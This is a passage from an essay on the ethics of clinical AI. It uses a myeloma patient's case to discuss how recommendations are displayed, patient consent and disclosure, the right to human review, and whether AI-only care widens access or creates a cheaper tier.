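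How the software displays its recommendations also matters. *Many roads lead to Rome* (Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) takes part of its title from its interviews with physicians: "the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road". If the software shows the violin maker's oncologist only the stronger treatment, he may not think to mention the gentler one. Showing both, with the trade-off between time and side effects, would help oncologist and patient decide. A list of options shouldn't look complete if it isn't, since radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses tended to choose from those five.

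Someone still has to choose the settings for patients who can't or don't want to state their preferences. *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation* draws on discourse ethics to seek a legitimate way to build ethical principles into clinical AI. Discourse ethics holds roughly that a rule is justified if everyone affected could accept it in a free and fair discussion. For myeloma, patients, families, oncologists and those who pay for treatment could agree on default settings and publish them. This would be more legitimate than leaving the choice to a developer's engineers, but a patient who disagrees with the defaults should still be able to choose different settings.

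Hidden values are more troubling when money is involved. The Cicero Institute's model bill would require AI providers to act only in the patient's best clinical interest, but it defines that duty to include "economic stewardship" of the patient's resources. It would require the system to consider clinical results, financial efficiency, coordination and convenience, but doesn't specify how to weigh them. It would also ban advertising during care, and forbid software from favouring an affiliated pharmacy or specialist without an objective advantage to the patient. These protections are useful, but the patient still wouldn't know whether the software ranked a treatment second because it was worse or because it was more expensive.

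### What the patient agrees to

If the software's ranking strongly influences which treatment the oncologist recommends, the violin maker has a good reason to know about it. Asking her permission to consult software may seem odd, since doctors don't normally ask permission to consult a textbook, but knowing about it would let her ask which treatment came second and whether the ranking factored in her work.

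Public Citizen wants disclosure whenever AI is involved in a clinical recommendation, including the extent to which a physician reviewed the recommendation. Patients might stop reading such notices if every scan and blood test came with one. It would be more useful to give detailed notice when knowing about the AI could change a patient's decision, and to list minor uses where patients can look them up.

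A deciding tool needs broader consent, because she is agreeing both to a treatment and to who chooses it. The Cicero Institute's bill sets out different wording for different systems:

| System | What the patient would learn | Her route to a human |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | AI will produce and carry out the decision, and a supervising clinician can intervene | She can ask for a human review, which may cost more or take longer |
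| Fully autonomous | The AI provider has no routine human oversight | She can seek care from a human provider of her choice |
| Fully autonomous, on a provisional licence | The state is still evaluating the system, and the law may limit some damages | The same as for other fully autonomous systems |

The wording is clear about who decides, but it omits the system's error rate and the goals behind its rankings. The violin maker would need both to decide whether to trust the system with her treatment. Under the third notice, a patient who consents to care also acknowledges that she may receive less compensation if that care injures her. A patient with no other source of care can hardly bargain over that condition.

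In some places, patients may not know that software is deciding. In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, Brown and Yamoah (2026) discuss tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software can classify chest X-rays without a trained reader on site. They write that nobody tells patients that AI analysed their X-ray or how often it is wrong, and that patients have no formal way to have a clinician check the result. In Ghana, some people's first contact with health care is a symptom-checking chatbot that may not make clear that an AI is assessing them.

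Their evidence is stronger on missing safeguards than on what patients know. For Zambia, they rely on studies and documents about eye and tuberculosis screening that do not mention telling patients about the AI, but nurses may have done so without it being recorded. They acknowledge that no systematic study has examined how patients in the region understand such systems. Such a study would be fairly cheap, because researchers could ask people leaving a clinic who or what had read their X-ray.

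Brown and Yamoah propose a consent process that explains the AI's role, explanations suited to local languages and literacy, and a human override built into the service. In many clinics, a short spoken explanation could cover the first two. The override is harder to provide in clinics that use the software because they have nobody who can read an X-ray.

### The right to ask for a human

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Explicit consent is one exception, but a person who consents can still ask for human intervention, explain her view and contest the decision. An advising tool usually falls outside this rule because a clinician formally decides. A patient whose doctor signs off on the tool's recommendation without reading it may therefore find it harder to claim a review than a patient who knows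 that software made the decision.

To contest a decision, the violin maker has to know that software made it and understand the main reasons. Suppose it rejected the gentler treatment because her record wrongly lists a heart condition. She could spot that mistake in seconds if she were shown that reason. She then needs a reviewer with the authority to change the order before treatment begins. Ideally, the reviewer should reach his own view before seeing the software's answer.

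Reviewing cases only when patients ask takes far less time than reviewing every case. At 20 minutes per review, it would take about 3,300 hours to review 10,000 patients, but about 170 if only 5% of them asked. But the patients who ask may be the most confident and best educated, while others don't know they can ask, or worry about annoying the clinic. Some reviews should therefore happen without a request, for example when a patient gives conflicting answers or seems not to understand the plan.

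The Cicero Institute's bill allows extra charges for human review of a supervised system's decision. A small fee might discourage pointless requests, but it would also discourage poor patients who have good reason to ask. A provider could refund the fee when the review changes the decision, or charge nothing for a first request.

The right also has limits. If the violin maker insists on a less accurate human decision, she takes most of the risk herself, as she would by refusing a recommended drug. But someone with suspected tuberculosis who waits three weeks for a human to read his X-ray may infect other people. The clinic could respect his request and still ask him to take precautions while he waits.

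### Better access or a cheaper tier of care

The physician and author Robert Wachter expects doctors using AI to give the best care and AI-only care to be medicine's "economy class". If he is right, poorer patients could get worse decisions and less attention. The JAMA essay instead predicts that AI alone will give the best care for the tasks it covers, in which case rich patients might pay extra for a doctor's attention and get slightly worse decisions.

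Whether AI-only care is fair depends partly on what it replaces. Suppose 1,000 people have a treatable cancer, but only 300 can see a specialist and the other 700 go to overstretched general clinics. Specialists choose a suitable treatment for 90% of their patients and general clinics for 60%, while the AI would do so for 85%. Without the AI, 690 people get a suitable treatment. If the AI replaces the general clinics, the total rises to 865. If an insurer then moves the specialists' 300 patients to the AI to save money, the total falls to 850.

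That is still far better than 690, so the whole change could look like a success in a report on average results. But the last step makes 15 people worse off to save the insurer money. The first step is much easier to defend, even though the AI is less accurate than a specialist, because those patients had no access to a specialist before. Requiring a specialist's approval for every patient would prevent the harmful step, but if no specialists were available to give it, the 700 would be left with the care they have now.

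The improvement could still prolong the shortage of oncologists. A government that can point to an AI service may feel less pressure to train oncologists or send them to rural areas, and people there might never get the examinations and procedures that software can't perform. The AI's errors may also harm them more. If developers trained it mostly on data from patients in large city hospitals, it may work less well for people unlike those patients, and someone without a family doctor may have nobody to notice when a treatment is failing.

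The Cicero Institute's bill shows how hard it is to divide benefits and risks fairly. During the provisional period, a state could restrict an AI service to areas with too few health professionals. People there would get access first, but they would also test the service while the bill limits some of the damages they could claim. Everyone else could then benefit from what the state learned.

The bill also lets patients in great need, including people who can't see a suitable clinician in time, use a service from outside its permitted area. But they need a referral or attestation from a licensed physician. The violin maker could get this from her oncologist, while someone without a doctor would first have to find one.
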